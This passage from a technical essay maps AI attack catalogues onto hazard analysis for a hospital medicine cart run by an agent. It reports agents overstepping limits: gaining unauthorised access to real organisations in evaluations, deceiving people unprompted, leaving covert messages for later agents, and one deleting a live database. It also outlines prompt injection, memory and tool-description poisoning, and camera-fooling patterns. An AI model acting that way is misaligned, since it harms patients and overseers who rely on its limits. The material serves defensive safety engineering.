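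The table shows a printed pattern and glare in the ontology's terms:

| Concept | Printed pattern | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A visitor wears the pattern | None |
| Initiator factor / vulnerability (shared) | The model misses people in certain patterns | The model misses people in strong light |
| Initiating event / incident (shared) | The model reports an empty corridor | The same |
| Hazard / consequence (shared) | The cart moves too close to a person | The same |
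| Mishap / event (shared) | The cart hits the person | The same |

The ontology passes this part of the test because the attack and the accident start differently but lead to the same incident. A log with this structure would therefore list one hazard with two causes. Adach's example, set in a quarry with self-driving electric vehicles, includes only the attack. A hacker feeds false data to a vehicle's battery management system, the battery explodes, and an operator is injured. A battery that overheated because of a manufacturing fault would have been a useful comparison, since the temperature monitoring she proposes might detect both problems.

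The ontology separates hazards from their consequences less well. Adach treats "hazard" and "consequence" as equivalent, and her examples are a battery explosion and a massive data breach. Both are closer to losses than to states that might lead to one. With such a broad concept, one analyst could enter "the cart moves too close to a person" as the hazard and another "the cart hits a person", which would recreate the duplicate.

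The quarry example shows how this could happen. It describes what seems to be a single battery fire using five concepts:

- Overheating is the threat.
- Combustion is the vulnerability.
- An unexpected conflagration is the incident.
- Ignition of the vehicle is the exposure.
- The explosion is the hazard.

The relations between these five concepts show that they belong to one chain. A spreadsheet export that leaves out the relations could easily list them in five separate rows, which could then be counted as five hazards.

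The ontology also has no concept for risk, which Adach leaves to future work. It can therefore show that two causes lead to one hazard, but not whether someone has counted a rate twice. Its 17 concepts don't include a catalogue entry, an owner or a status. Adach checked the ontology for redundancy and found no two concepts with identical definitions, but she didn't test whether two teams using it would record the same hazard only once. The cart's team could borrow the idea of shared concepts and keep its ordinary hazard log for everything else.

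### The case for two records

Some organisations have good reasons to keep safety and security records apart. A detailed description of how to fool the cart's camera would help an attacker, so only a few people should see it, but every engineer and ward manager should be able to read the hazard log. Attacks also change faster than the cart's brakes do, and a safety team may not want to reopen an approved record each time a catalogue changes. The two teams may answer to different auditors. Estimating the risk of an attack also differs from estimating the risk of glare, because an attacker might adapt when the manufacturer improves the camera.

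Working separately can also help early on. A safety engineer and a security analyst who list causes independently may each find some that the other missed, and a joint session could lose some of these if one person dominates it.

These are reasons to restrict the details and separate the early work, but not to rate the same hazard twice. The teams can make their lists independently, then agree on one set of hazards, each with one identifier. The security team keeps the pattern's design and the test results in a restricted file under "H1". In the shared log, the attack's line under H1 reads "deliberate interference with the camera" and gives an owner and a contribution to the rate. A manager can then see the total for H1 without learning how to carry out the attack.

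If the team can't estimate a rate for the attack, it shouldn't enter zero to complete the total. It can give the total for accidents, mark the attack as "not estimated", and choose controls based on how badly the cart could injure someone if the attack succeeded.

A single record is harder to keep when two organisations are involved. The cart's manufacturer and the hospital may each have a legal duty to keep their own records, and neither may want to share everything. They can still agree which of them rates each hazard. The manufacturer could rate H1, since it knows the cart's stopping distance. The hospital could then cite that rating in its own log by identifier and version, and add local causes, such as a corridor with low winter sun. If the hospital thinks a local cause raises the rate, it should ask the manufacturer to revise the shared estimate instead of adding a second H1.

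## What do agentic AI catalogues add for agents that use tools?

The cart's dispatcher is a tool-using agent, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. OWASP's LLM list deals with the dangers of such agents mainly under Excessive Agency. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that OWASP's volunteers wanted to go deeper, so in December 2025 they published a separate list of ten risks for agents. Several other catalogues also cover agents:

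- **Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations** is a longer OWASP document from February 2025. Its first version has fifteen threats, and OWASP updated it to match the top ten.
- **ATLAS** has techniques for discovering an agent's configuration, changing it, poisoning the agent's memory and sending data out through its tools.
- **MAESTRO** is a threat modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It divides an agentic system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the other agents and users around it, and asks how a weakness in one layer could affect another.
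- **Microsoft's taxonomy** lists ways in which agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) sorts failures by whether they damage security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents.
- **NIST's draft of November 2026** has an agentic index, which NIST intends for precise references to single attacks.

### Memory, tools, permissions and messages

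A chatbot without memory does not retain a malicious message after the conversation ends, but an agent that saves notes can act on one weeks later. OWASP covers this under Memory & Context Poisoning. ATLAS distinguishes between an agent's memory and a single conversation, and the two need different responses. If a visitor has corrupted one conversation with the cart's dispatcher, staff can end it, but if the false information is in the dispatcher's memory, they have to find it, delete it and check every delivery since the dispatcher saved it.

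OWASP has three entries about tools. Tool Misuse covers harmful use of a legitimate tool, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers tools that somebody has tampered with, and Unexpected Code Execution covers text that ends up running as a program.

One new entry in Microsoft's updated taxonomy (2026) covers attacks on plugins and on MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A model reads a tool's description to learn when to use it, so an attacker can change an agent's behaviour by poisoning the description. A malicious MCP server can also override the behaviour of trusted ones. Suppose the hospital gives the dispatcher a tool for booking lifts whose description contains a false rule about when to unlock drawers. That rule could lead to H2, the wrong medicine or the wrong person at an open drawer, and an analyst who examined only the drawer tool would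 miss it.

Another new Microsoft entry covers agents that reveal how they work, including which tools they have and what triggers a request for human approval. Microsoft considers such leaks mostly a reputational problem for a simple chatbot, but for an agent they help an attacker plan. If the dispatcher tells a visitor that it asks for approval only before unlocking strong painkillers, the visitor learns that it unlocks the other drawers without approval. In the hazard log, this leak is an enabling step, like model extraction.

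OWASP's entry on permissions is Identity & Privilege Abuse. TechInformed describes government guidance on a related problem, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that person can't do directly. The action may look legitimate in the records because it runs under the agent's identity. For example, a visitor with no right to open a drawer could manipulate the dispatcher, which has that right, into opening it, and the drawer's records would show a valid command. A hospital that estimated the rate of such attacks by counting unauthorised commands would probably get zero even if attacks had occurred.

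The cart described so far involves no messages between agents, but it would if the pharmacy added an agent to tell the dispatcher which medicine is in which drawer. OWASP's Insecure Inter-Agent Communication covers forged messages between the two, and Microsoft classes communication failures between agents as new. Checking the sender's identity would stop a forgery, but it wouldn't help if the pharmacy agent itself were wrong.

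OWASP's top ten also has an entry, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, that concerns the people who supervise agents. SC Media reports OWASP's warning that people may approve harmful actions because an agent seems authoritative or expert. The longer OWASP document includes the threat of overwhelming the person who approves an agent's actions, though this threat has no entry of its own in the top ten. Approvers can easily be overwhelmed by accident. For example, a nurse who gets forty approval requests in a shift may stop reading them.

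Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", and their announcement names an incident for six of the ten. The other four are privilege abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust. Three of these involve interactions between agents or with people, which tests of a single model are unlikely to reveal. The lack of a named incident is therefore a poor reason to leave them out.

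### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's study of incidents involving OpenClaw. MITRE mapped the incidents to ATLAS tactics and techniques, drew each attack as a flow of steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. It concluded that systems built around AI give attackers new ways to run an exploit.

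A defender who blocks a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once. But the techniques described as most likely are those seen in the OpenClaw incidents, and a hospital dispatch agent with three or four tools may face different attacks.

A chokepoint for attacks also isn't necessarily one for accidents. If three attacks on the dispatcher all depend on planting text in a ward message, a filter on ward messages might stop all three, but it wouldn't help if the dispatcher got a bed number wrong by itself. A check on unlock commands would cover more, because all three attacks and the mistake end in one.

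### The dispatcher as a control structure

A control structure helps an analyst see where each catalogue entry could act. In this control structure for the dispatcher, commands and requests mostly go down, and feedback comes up.

```
 Ward staff                 Pharmacy agent
   |    ^                         |
 1 |    | 2                     3 |
   v    |                         v
 +---------------------------------+   4
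 |  Dispatcher's language model    |<------> Memory
 +---------------------------------+
   |    ^
 5 |    | 6
   v    |
 Tools (drawers, routes, patient list)
   |    ^
 7 |    | 8
   v    |
 Cart (drawer locks, motor, sensors)
```

| Link | What it carries | Agentic entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff to model | Delivery requests | Agent Goal Hijack (OWASP) |
| 2. Model to staff | Reports and requests for approval | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (OWASP); Capability / Architecture Disclosure (Microsoft) |
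| 3. Pharmacy agent to model | Which medicine is in which drawer | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (OWASP) |
| 4. Model and memory | Notes about beds, patients and habits | Memory & Context Poisoning (OWASP); AI Agent Context Poisoning (ATLAS) |
| 5. Model to tools | Requests to unlock drawers or set routes | Tool Misuse (OWASP); Identity & Privilege Abuse (OWASP) |
| 6. Tools to model | Results and tool descriptions | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (OWASP); MCP / Plugin Abuse (Microsoft) |
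| 7. Tools to cart | Unlock commands and routes | None |
| 8. Cart to tools | Position and drawer status | None |

Agent Goal Hijack is OWASP's name for an attack that redirects what an agent is trying to do, often through hidden instructions. Unexpected Code Execution belongs in the box for the tools. Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents don't fit any single link.

The two links without an entry are the closest to the patient. Someone on the hospital network could forge an unlock command on link 7, or a broken sensor on link 8 could report an open drawer as closed. ATT&CK and ordinary fault analysis cover these problems, but a team that used only agentic catalogues could examine the language model thoroughly and still miss them.

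### When is it unsafe to unlock a drawer?

The next step in STPA is to ask how the command "unlock drawer" could lead to a hazard.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The dispatcher doesn't unlock the drawer when the right nurse comes for an urgent medicine | H3 |
| Given | The dispatcher unlocks a drawer while someone other than the intended recipient stands at it | H2 |
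| Given | The dispatcher unlocks another patient's drawer for the right nurse | H2 |
| Too early | The dispatcher unlocks the drawer while the cart is still in a public corridor | H2 |
| Too late | The dispatcher unlocks the drawer after the time when the patient needs the medicine | H3 |
| Stopped too soon | The dispatcher locks the drawer again before the nurse has taken every packet | H3 |
| Continued too long | The dispatcher leaves the drawer unlocked after the nurse walks away | H2 |

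All of these apply to both attacks and accidents. Security reviewers can easily forget the lines that lead to H3 (medicine arrives too late), because the obvious response to an attack is to make drawers harder to open. Each extra approval makes H2 less likely but H3 more likely.

The second line could come about with or without an attacker. In both cases, the hospital hasn't fitted badge readers to the drawers.

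In the version with an attacker, a visitor sends the dispatcher a message, supposedly from a nurse, saying that the patient in bed 4 has asked a relative to collect her medicine. The dispatcher saves this as a standing arrangement. That evening the cart arrives while the visitor is at the bedside, and the dispatcher unlocks the drawer, which appears in the records as an ordinary delivery.

A hazard can arise without an attacker. A nurse tells the dispatcher that the patient in bed 4 is going home and that his daughter will collect his medicine. The nurse means today only, but the dispatcher saves this as a standing arrangement for bed 4. The next day a new patient is in the bed, and the dispatcher unlocks the drawer for her visitor.

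In both scenarios the dispatcher's process model is wrong about who may collect the medicine. But the same controls don't fix both:

| Control | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Only nurses who have logged in can create an arrangement | Prevents it, unless the visitor uses a nurse's account | No effect |
| Arrangements expire at midnight | No effect on the same day | Prevents it |
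| The drawer opens only with a nurse's badge | Prevents it, unless the visitor has a badge | Prevents it |

The merging rule keeps the scenarios as two causes under H2 because they need partly different controls. The badge reader works against both, but it would also stop the daughter from collecting her father's medicine by herself. A nurse would have to come to the cart, which takes time on a busy ward.

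### Why Rogue Agents and Cascading Failures mix attacks and accidents

OWASP defines both risks by what happens after something has gone wrong, whatever started it. *Cascading Failures*, a training course from the security vendor Snyk, explains that the first fault could be a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted tool response. The entry is distinct because of how the fault spreads from agent to agent.

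Suppose the pharmacy agent shifts the patient names on a list of twelve drawers by one place, so eleven drawers get the wrong name and the last gets none. The dispatcher saves the list and tells nurses which drawer to use, and the nurses believe it. Either a software bug or a forged message could cause the shift.

This single event could harm eleven patients. If the team treated it as eleven independent errors, they would badly underestimate the chance of all eleven happening on the same day. Cascading Failures is therefore most useful as a reminder to consider severity. It belongs in a note on the hazard row, with the bug and the forged message listed underneath as causes.

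SC Media lists OWASP's signs of a cascade, including rapid spread and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. An alarm based on these signs could work without identifying the cause. For example, the hospital could stop deliveries when nurses report two wrong packets within an hour.

The Rogue Agents entry has a similar structure. According to SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM*, another vendor's guide, a prompt injection may turn an agent rogue, but the risk concerns what the agent does once it starts acting outside its purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, however, illustrate the entry with a case where a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database with no attacker involved.

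Listing "rogue agent" as a cause of H2 explains very little, and the only control that follows from it is switching the dispatcher off. An analyst using STPA would go on to ask why the dispatcher's goals or its picture of the ward had become wrong. The cause might be a poisoned memory, a badly written instruction or a model update, and each has a different remedy.

Microsoft's division of failures into security and safety doesn't separate attacks from accidents either. Microsoft defines security failures by the loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity they cause, and safety failures largely by harm to users or society. If the dispatcher unlocks a drawer that nobody asked it to open, the system has lost integrity and a patient may come to harm, so the failure fits both groups.

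### The October 2026 definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies defined an "SI control incident" in a way that does depend on who caused the agent's action. They were NIST, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. "SI" is the new US federal term for AI. The definition is part of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

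As the National Law Review summarises it, a control incident has three parts:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed them.
3. The actions compromise rules, controls or security measures that the operator set to limit the task or to keep people in charge. These can be explicit or implicit.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the harm, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target. The agencies' examples include agents that make unauthorised payments or manipulate physical actuators in unauthorised ways. A drawer lock is a physical actuator, so the dispatcher could cause a control incident.

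The agencies consider an agent's actions instructed if they result from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately put in the model. They therefore don't count these actions as control incidents, even if the agent does exactly what it would do in one.

Another category covers near misses, events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If the dispatcher tried to unlock every drawer and the locks held, that would probably count as a near miss.

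"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in STPA, where any command is a control action. In STPA, for example, an unlock command is a control action even when the dispatcher follows every rule.

The practices mainly concern systems that aren't yet on sale. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA's description of the audience, which emphasises "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, but a hospital with an ordinary dispatcher is very different from the intended reader.

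In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition excludes injected and backdoored actions. This is a fair complaint for a hospital, since a patient who takes the wrong medicine is equally ill whether or not an attack caused the error. The exclusion makes more sense for a developer who wants to know whether a model breaks rules by itself, because they would learn less from a count that included attacks.

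### When an injected message is only part of the cause

The definition is easy to apply when an attacker orders the exact action or when there is no attacker. Four cases involving the cart, all of which lead to H2, show where it becomes harder.

| Case | Did anyone instruct the action? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor's hidden text says to open drawer three, and the dispatcher opens it | Yes, an adversary | No |
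| The dispatcher unlocks every drawer at once to save time, although the hospital forbids this | No | Yes |
| The dispatcher reads "bed 14" as "bed 4" and unlocks the wrong drawer | No | Unclear, because the dispatcher was trying to follow its instructions |
| A visitor's hidden text falsely says that a delivery is urgent, and the dispatcher unlocks every drawer to save time | The visitor asked for speed, not for open drawers | Unclear |

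In the last case, the visitor's text and the dispatcher's own error both contribute. The drawers might have stayed shut without the text, which suggests that the injection caused the action. But the visitor never mentioned drawers. The National Law Review describes the central question as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The dispatcher did, because it broke a rule without being told to.

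One solution is to classify each action separately, since the definition refers to actions. The agent was instructed to move the delivery to the front of the queue, but it unlocked every drawer without being instructed to. On this reading, the event contains both a prompt injection and a control incident.

The team can check this reading by simulating the same delivery many times with no message about urgency, with a nurse's honest message that the delivery is urgent, and with the visitor's text. Suppose the dispatcher unlocks every drawer in 2 of 200 runs without a message, 58 of 200 with the nurse's message and 60 of 200 with the visitor's text. The visitor's text then has about the same effect as the nurse's message, so the fault lies in how the dispatcher reacts to urgency. If the nurse's message led to only 3 such runs, something other than urgency in the visitor's text would be making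 the dispatcher unlock the drawers, and "instructed" would be a better label.

Given the first set of results, a filter for malicious text would leave most of the problem unsolved, because nurses send urgent messages every day. The hospital would need to fix how the dispatcher responds to those messages.

To run this test, the hospital needs a record of what the dispatcher read, what was in its memory and which tools it tried to use. The agencies recommend keeping such records, including rejected tool calls. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The hospital would face the same conflict because ward messages contain a lot of sensitive information.

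NIST may also include the distinction in its general guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The visitor's urgent message could fall under both, so a hospital that reported under each part could count one open drawer as two incidents.

### Laboratory incidents in 2026

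In 2026, several developers and evaluators reported that agents had acted outside their limits. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and some of them acted against real people and organisations. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 unauthorised actions in total, and that investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these figures don't show how often commercial agents would do the same.

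Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that some agents deceived people although nobody had told them to. AISI described the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. This fits the definition of a control incident well. It also adds a possible loss scenario in which the dispatcher tells a nurse something false to get a delivery finished.

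Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but the rate means little without knowing how many runs gave a model the opportunity to gain such access.

These three incidents are another hard case for the definition. The evaluators had asked the models to attack targets in an exercise and had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access. According to Help Net Security, one model identified the systems as real and continued. Another also identified them as real but then reasoned that it was in a simulation. A third concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

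The first model clearly exceeded its mandate. The second is harder to classify, because it was following its instructions with false information about where it was. In STPA, both cases would start from a wrong process model that came from the evaluators, and the analyst would then ask what feedback could have corrected it. The hospital could face a similar problem if a technician told the dispatcher that it was in a test while the cart was on a real ward.

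In the AISI tests, one agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. Nobody had planned for the agents to communicate this way, so the link wouldn't have appeared in a control structure based on the design. For the cart, the team could list every place that both the dispatcher and the pharmacy agent can read and write, such as the comments field of a delivery record, and add each one to the diagram.

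A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. Its author believes the real number is over 80 and says about half of the incidents reached someone outside the laboratory. The higher figure is his own tally, and his company sells security products, but even 30 accounts justify asking what the dispatcher might do without an attacker.

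### STPA applied to a frontier AI agent

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an agent that is much more capable than the dispatcher and that an AI company uses for its own research. The control structure includes developers, an auditor and security staff as well as software. Mylius chose one hazard from a list of 18 for a demonstration and explored four unsafe control actions in detail.

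Some of the causes Mylius found are technical. For example, a bug could prevent the system from clearing the agent's memory, with no feedback to show that the command had failed. Others are organisational. Staff might notice a problem but delay a shutdown because of a deadline, and the security team might lack the authority to insist.

No title in OWASP's agentic top ten suggests that last cause. The dispatcher's diagram doesn't show it either, because the diagram omits whoever can suspend the dispatcher. Suppose the team adds a ward manager who can suspend it. After a drawer opens for the wrong person, the manager might hesitate to suspend the dispatcher because medicines are piling up, and a drawer could open for the wrong person again (H2). Suspending the dispatcher without good reason, or for too long, could make medicine late (H3). Mylius's table for the shutdown command also lists a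 hazard for acting too late and a drawback for acting unnecessarily.

Mylius compared the STPA results with a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The analysis identified causes that the sketch hadn't made explicit. This is limited evidence for STPA, since the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The analysis also started from a list of hazards that Mylius assumed earlier threat modelling had produced, so it can't show whether STPA would have found hazards that a catalogue missed.

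As an example of the effort involved, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and the service wasn't an AI agent. The dispatcher has far fewer parts than that service, so its analysis should take much less time.

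The diagram is also useful after an accident. Mylius points out that CAST, a related method for investigating accidents, uses the same kind of control structure. If the wrong drawer opened, the hospital could use its existing diagram to trace what happened on each link, without first deciding whether the event was an attack or a control incident.

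## Can the mitigations in a catalogue serve as safety requirements or barriers?

Catalogues list defences as well as attacks, and a team may copy the defences straight into the controls column of its hazard log. A defence such as "Detect adversarial inputs" is too vague to test as a control for H1, the cart moving too close to a person. It also doesn't necessarily prevent the hazard, because a detector can raise an alarm without stopping the cart.

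### What a mitigation leaves out

An engineer can verify a safety requirement only if it names a component, sets a measurable criterion, and states the conditions of use and the means of verification. Catalogue mitigations rarely include all four, because catalogues cover many kinds of system.

ATLAS mitigations are mostly short pieces of advice. For multi-sensor fusion, MITRE recommends independent physical sensors, such as cameras, radar and laser scanners, so that manipulating one doesn't "overly influence" the model's predictions. This comes close to naming a component, but "overly" is not measurable. The life-cycle stages indicate when a team should do the work, but not the speeds or lighting conditions in which the result has to hold.

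OWASP's *Threats through use*, part of its AI Exchange, organises its advice by threat, so the controls for evasion appear under the description of the attack. It also separates physical evasion, such as altering a traffic sign, from digital evasion, such as altering an image file. This distinction helps to specify a control's conditions of use, since a check on image files does not protect against an altered sign.

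The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) describes research methods, what each assumes about the attacker and where it has failed. This is useful when planning verification, but the evidence comes from research datasets, not hospital corridors.

### One mitigation rewritten for the cart

Multi-sensor fusion could become this requirement:

| Part | Requirement for the cart |
|---|---|
| Component | A laser distance sensor wired directly to the brakes |
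| Criterion | The cart stops at least 0.3 metres from a person, whatever the camera model reports |
| Conditions of use | Speed up to 1 metre per second; full load; a person who is standing, on crutches or in a wheelchair, and at least 1.2 metres ahead when they come into view |
| Verification | 300 runs towards dummies, with the camera model's output fixed at "empty corridor", and no failures |
| Origin | AML.M0009, ATLAS version 2026.07 |

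If the sensor takes up to 0.2 seconds to react, the cart travels up to 0.2 metres in that time and another 0.7 metres while braking, so it stops at least 0.3 metres from someone who was 1.2 metres ahead. If the cart passes all 300 runs, the team can be about 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such runs, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Because the testers set the camera model's output to a fixed value, they don't need to know how an attacker would fool the model. The same runs cover errors caused by a printed pattern, poisoned labels or glare. The team needs a separate requirement for corners, such as a lower speed limit, because these runs don't cover someone who steps out from a corner one metre ahead.

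The direct wire also matters because, under MITRE's wording, a developer could feed the camera and the laser into a single model. If poisoned labels had taught that model to ignore wheelchair users, it might ignore them in the laser data too.

Some mitigations describe an activity, so they can't become requirements on a component. The AI Red Team entry, which MITRE added in July 2026, is one of these, but it helps with verification. Its guidance is to define success criteria in advance, measure effects on the whole system, and turn confirmed failures into regression tests or conditions for deployment, though the team still has to choose any numerical thresholds.

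### Which mitigations are barriers?

A barrier is a control that can by itself stop a causal factor from becoming a loss. Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to combine the frequency of a cause, the probability that each protection layer fails and the severity of the consequences, as the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* explains. In LOPA, they may count a safeguard as a barrier only if it is an independent protection layer.

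Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 consultancy guide, gives three minimum tests for a safeguard. It must be effective, meaning it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of the other layers. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check periodically that it still works. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, teams usually settle the first two tests during the analysis but often ignore the third until someone has to do an audit.

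A safeguard can be independent of the cause in one scenario but not in another. Primatech gives the example of an operator's error that the same operator is supposed to correct. Suppose a nurse on the ward has to approve each unlock command. Her approval is independent of the cause if a visitor types a malicious message, but not if she pasted in the text containing the hidden instruction herself, because she already believes that text is genuine.

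Applied to the cart, the tests might sort ATLAS mitigations like this:

| Mitigation | Role on the cart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-sensor fusion | Barrier for H1 | The second sensor can brake the cart without the camera model |
| Agent permissions | Barrier for part of H2 | The lock controller refuses to open drawers outside the current delivery, but it can't tell who is standing there |
| Human approval of actions | Barrier for H2 in some scenarios | The approver can stop a wrong command if they didn't help to cause it |
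| Model hardening, ensembles, training data sanitisation | Support | The camera model makes fewer mistakes, so the cart relies on its barriers less often |
| Checksums and code signing | Support | They can reveal altered software, including a barrier's own |
| Query limits | Support | They slow an attacker's preparations |
| Logging | Support | Auditors can see whether a barrier worked |
| User training, AI bill of materials, red teaming | Organisational | People have to act on what they learn |

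An analyst can't sort the mitigations by their ATLAS categories, because the categories have a different purpose. MITRE files human approval under "Technical - AI" and access control for production models under "Policy". The titles can also mislead. User Training, for example, covers supply chain risks for developers, and deepfakes and phishing for users. A nurse who had completed it might still not check that the name on a packet matches the patient's.

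### When two controls fail together

Suppose two filters screen ward messages for hidden instructions, and each misses one malicious message in ten. The chance that a message gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If two filters each miss one in ten malicious messages and their misses are independent, the fraction that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. But if both run on the same language model, a message that gets past the first will probably get past the second. If the second misses 80% of the messages that the first misses, the fraction is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Each filter still misses one in ten, but eight times as many malicious messages get through as the team expected.

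Even a weak correlation between two filters' misses can make it much more likely that both miss. If each filter misses with probability *p* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.2, that is 0.028, almost three times the 0.01 for independent filters.

Using different models helps less than it might seem. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attacks developed on one model often work on another, and cite research which found that different models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. MITRE tells developers to build ensembles from sufficiently diverse models, but gives no test for whether models are diverse enough. The team can run the same set of malicious messages through both filters and count those that pass both. Multiplying the rates at which messages pass each filter would assume that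 the filters fail independently, which is what the team is trying to check.

A team that counts both filters in full despite a shared weakness credits one control twice. Primatech recommends crediting only one of two layers that share a cause of failure, and suggests that a cautious analyst credit the one more likely to fail. In the example, this gives 0.1, which is slightly pessimistic but much closer to 0.08 than 0.01 is.

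The distance sensor and the bumper switch are better candidates for separate credit. The sensor applies the brakes, the switch cuts the motor, and neither relies on a machine-learning model. They could still fail together, for example if a technician turned both off for a repair and forgot to turn them back on.

### A detection rate is not a failure probability

Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail by testing many relays, but they can't estimate a detector's failure rate under attack the same way, because the attacker chooses the input. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the printed patterns in a test. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can keep trying new patterns until one gets through. If each has an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one of *n* patterns works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 patterns and 95% for 60. The attacker then wears the pattern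 that worked, and the detector may fail against it almost every time.

Published defences have often failed under attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs and another that defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for each. They add that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it, since many defences look powerful but fail against unforeseen attacks.

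A measured rate still has some value, because many attackers don't optimise their attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found that the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A detector that stops such tricks would make the cart safer against casual troublemakers.

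The hazard log could therefore record "caught 190 of 200 known patterns; testers had no access to the detector". In the risk calculation for a determined attacker, the team should assume that the detector fails. The team can't treat the distance sensor as immune either, since someone could tape over it. But the attacker would have to reach the cart to do that, and the sensor can test itself and hold the brakes on if something blocks its view.

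### Limits that NIST acknowledges

Three types of defence against evasion have held up best, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Adversarial training adds attacks with correct labels to the training data. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input and takes the most likely prediction, which gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size. Formal verification means trying to prove how a network will behave, which takes a lot of computation and scales poorly. All three involve trade-offs between robustness and accuracy, and need extra computation. The guarantee from smoothing may be of little use against a patterned coat, because a bold pattern can change an image by more than the guarantee covers.

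Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in its standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that any defence has limits when an attacker targets a whole subgroup, such as wheelchair users. If wheelchair users appear in 0.5% of the test images, a camera model that misses all of them loses only half a percentage point of overall accuracy and could still meet a requirement of 99% accuracy. The team should therefore set a separate criterion for wheelchair users and test the model against it on images that the labelling company never handled.

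For indirect prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues write that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". This judgement dates from March 2025, so newer defences may do better. They advise designers to assume that attacks will succeed when a model reads untrusted text, and to design the system accordingly. For example, designers can use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a well-defined interface. A safety engineer would similarly put the barrier outside the model, in the cart's drawer lock rather than in the dispatcher.

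### Which defence gets the credit?

A system with several defences may pass a security test without anyone knowing which defence worked. To find out, Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small test servers. The first had no defences. The second had only a filter for eight kinds of suspicious phrase, and the third had only usage limits: a cap on output length, a list of permitted models and a maximum of five requests per second. The fourth had the filter and the usage limits, plus a login for its list of tools and a scrubber for passwords and personal data.

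An attack simulator sent 17 probes, covering five of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 LLM list, and counted signs of vulnerability:

| OWASP risk | No defences | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
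| **Total** | **40** | **25** | **6** | **0** |

The usage limits seem to stop prompt injection, although they don't examine message content. Maiorano traced this to the simulator, which sent its probes so quickly that the server rejected the later ones. An attacker who sent them more slowly would have got through. The rate limit was credited with protection it couldn't provide, and an operator who later relaxed it for a busy customer could expose an unrelated weakness.

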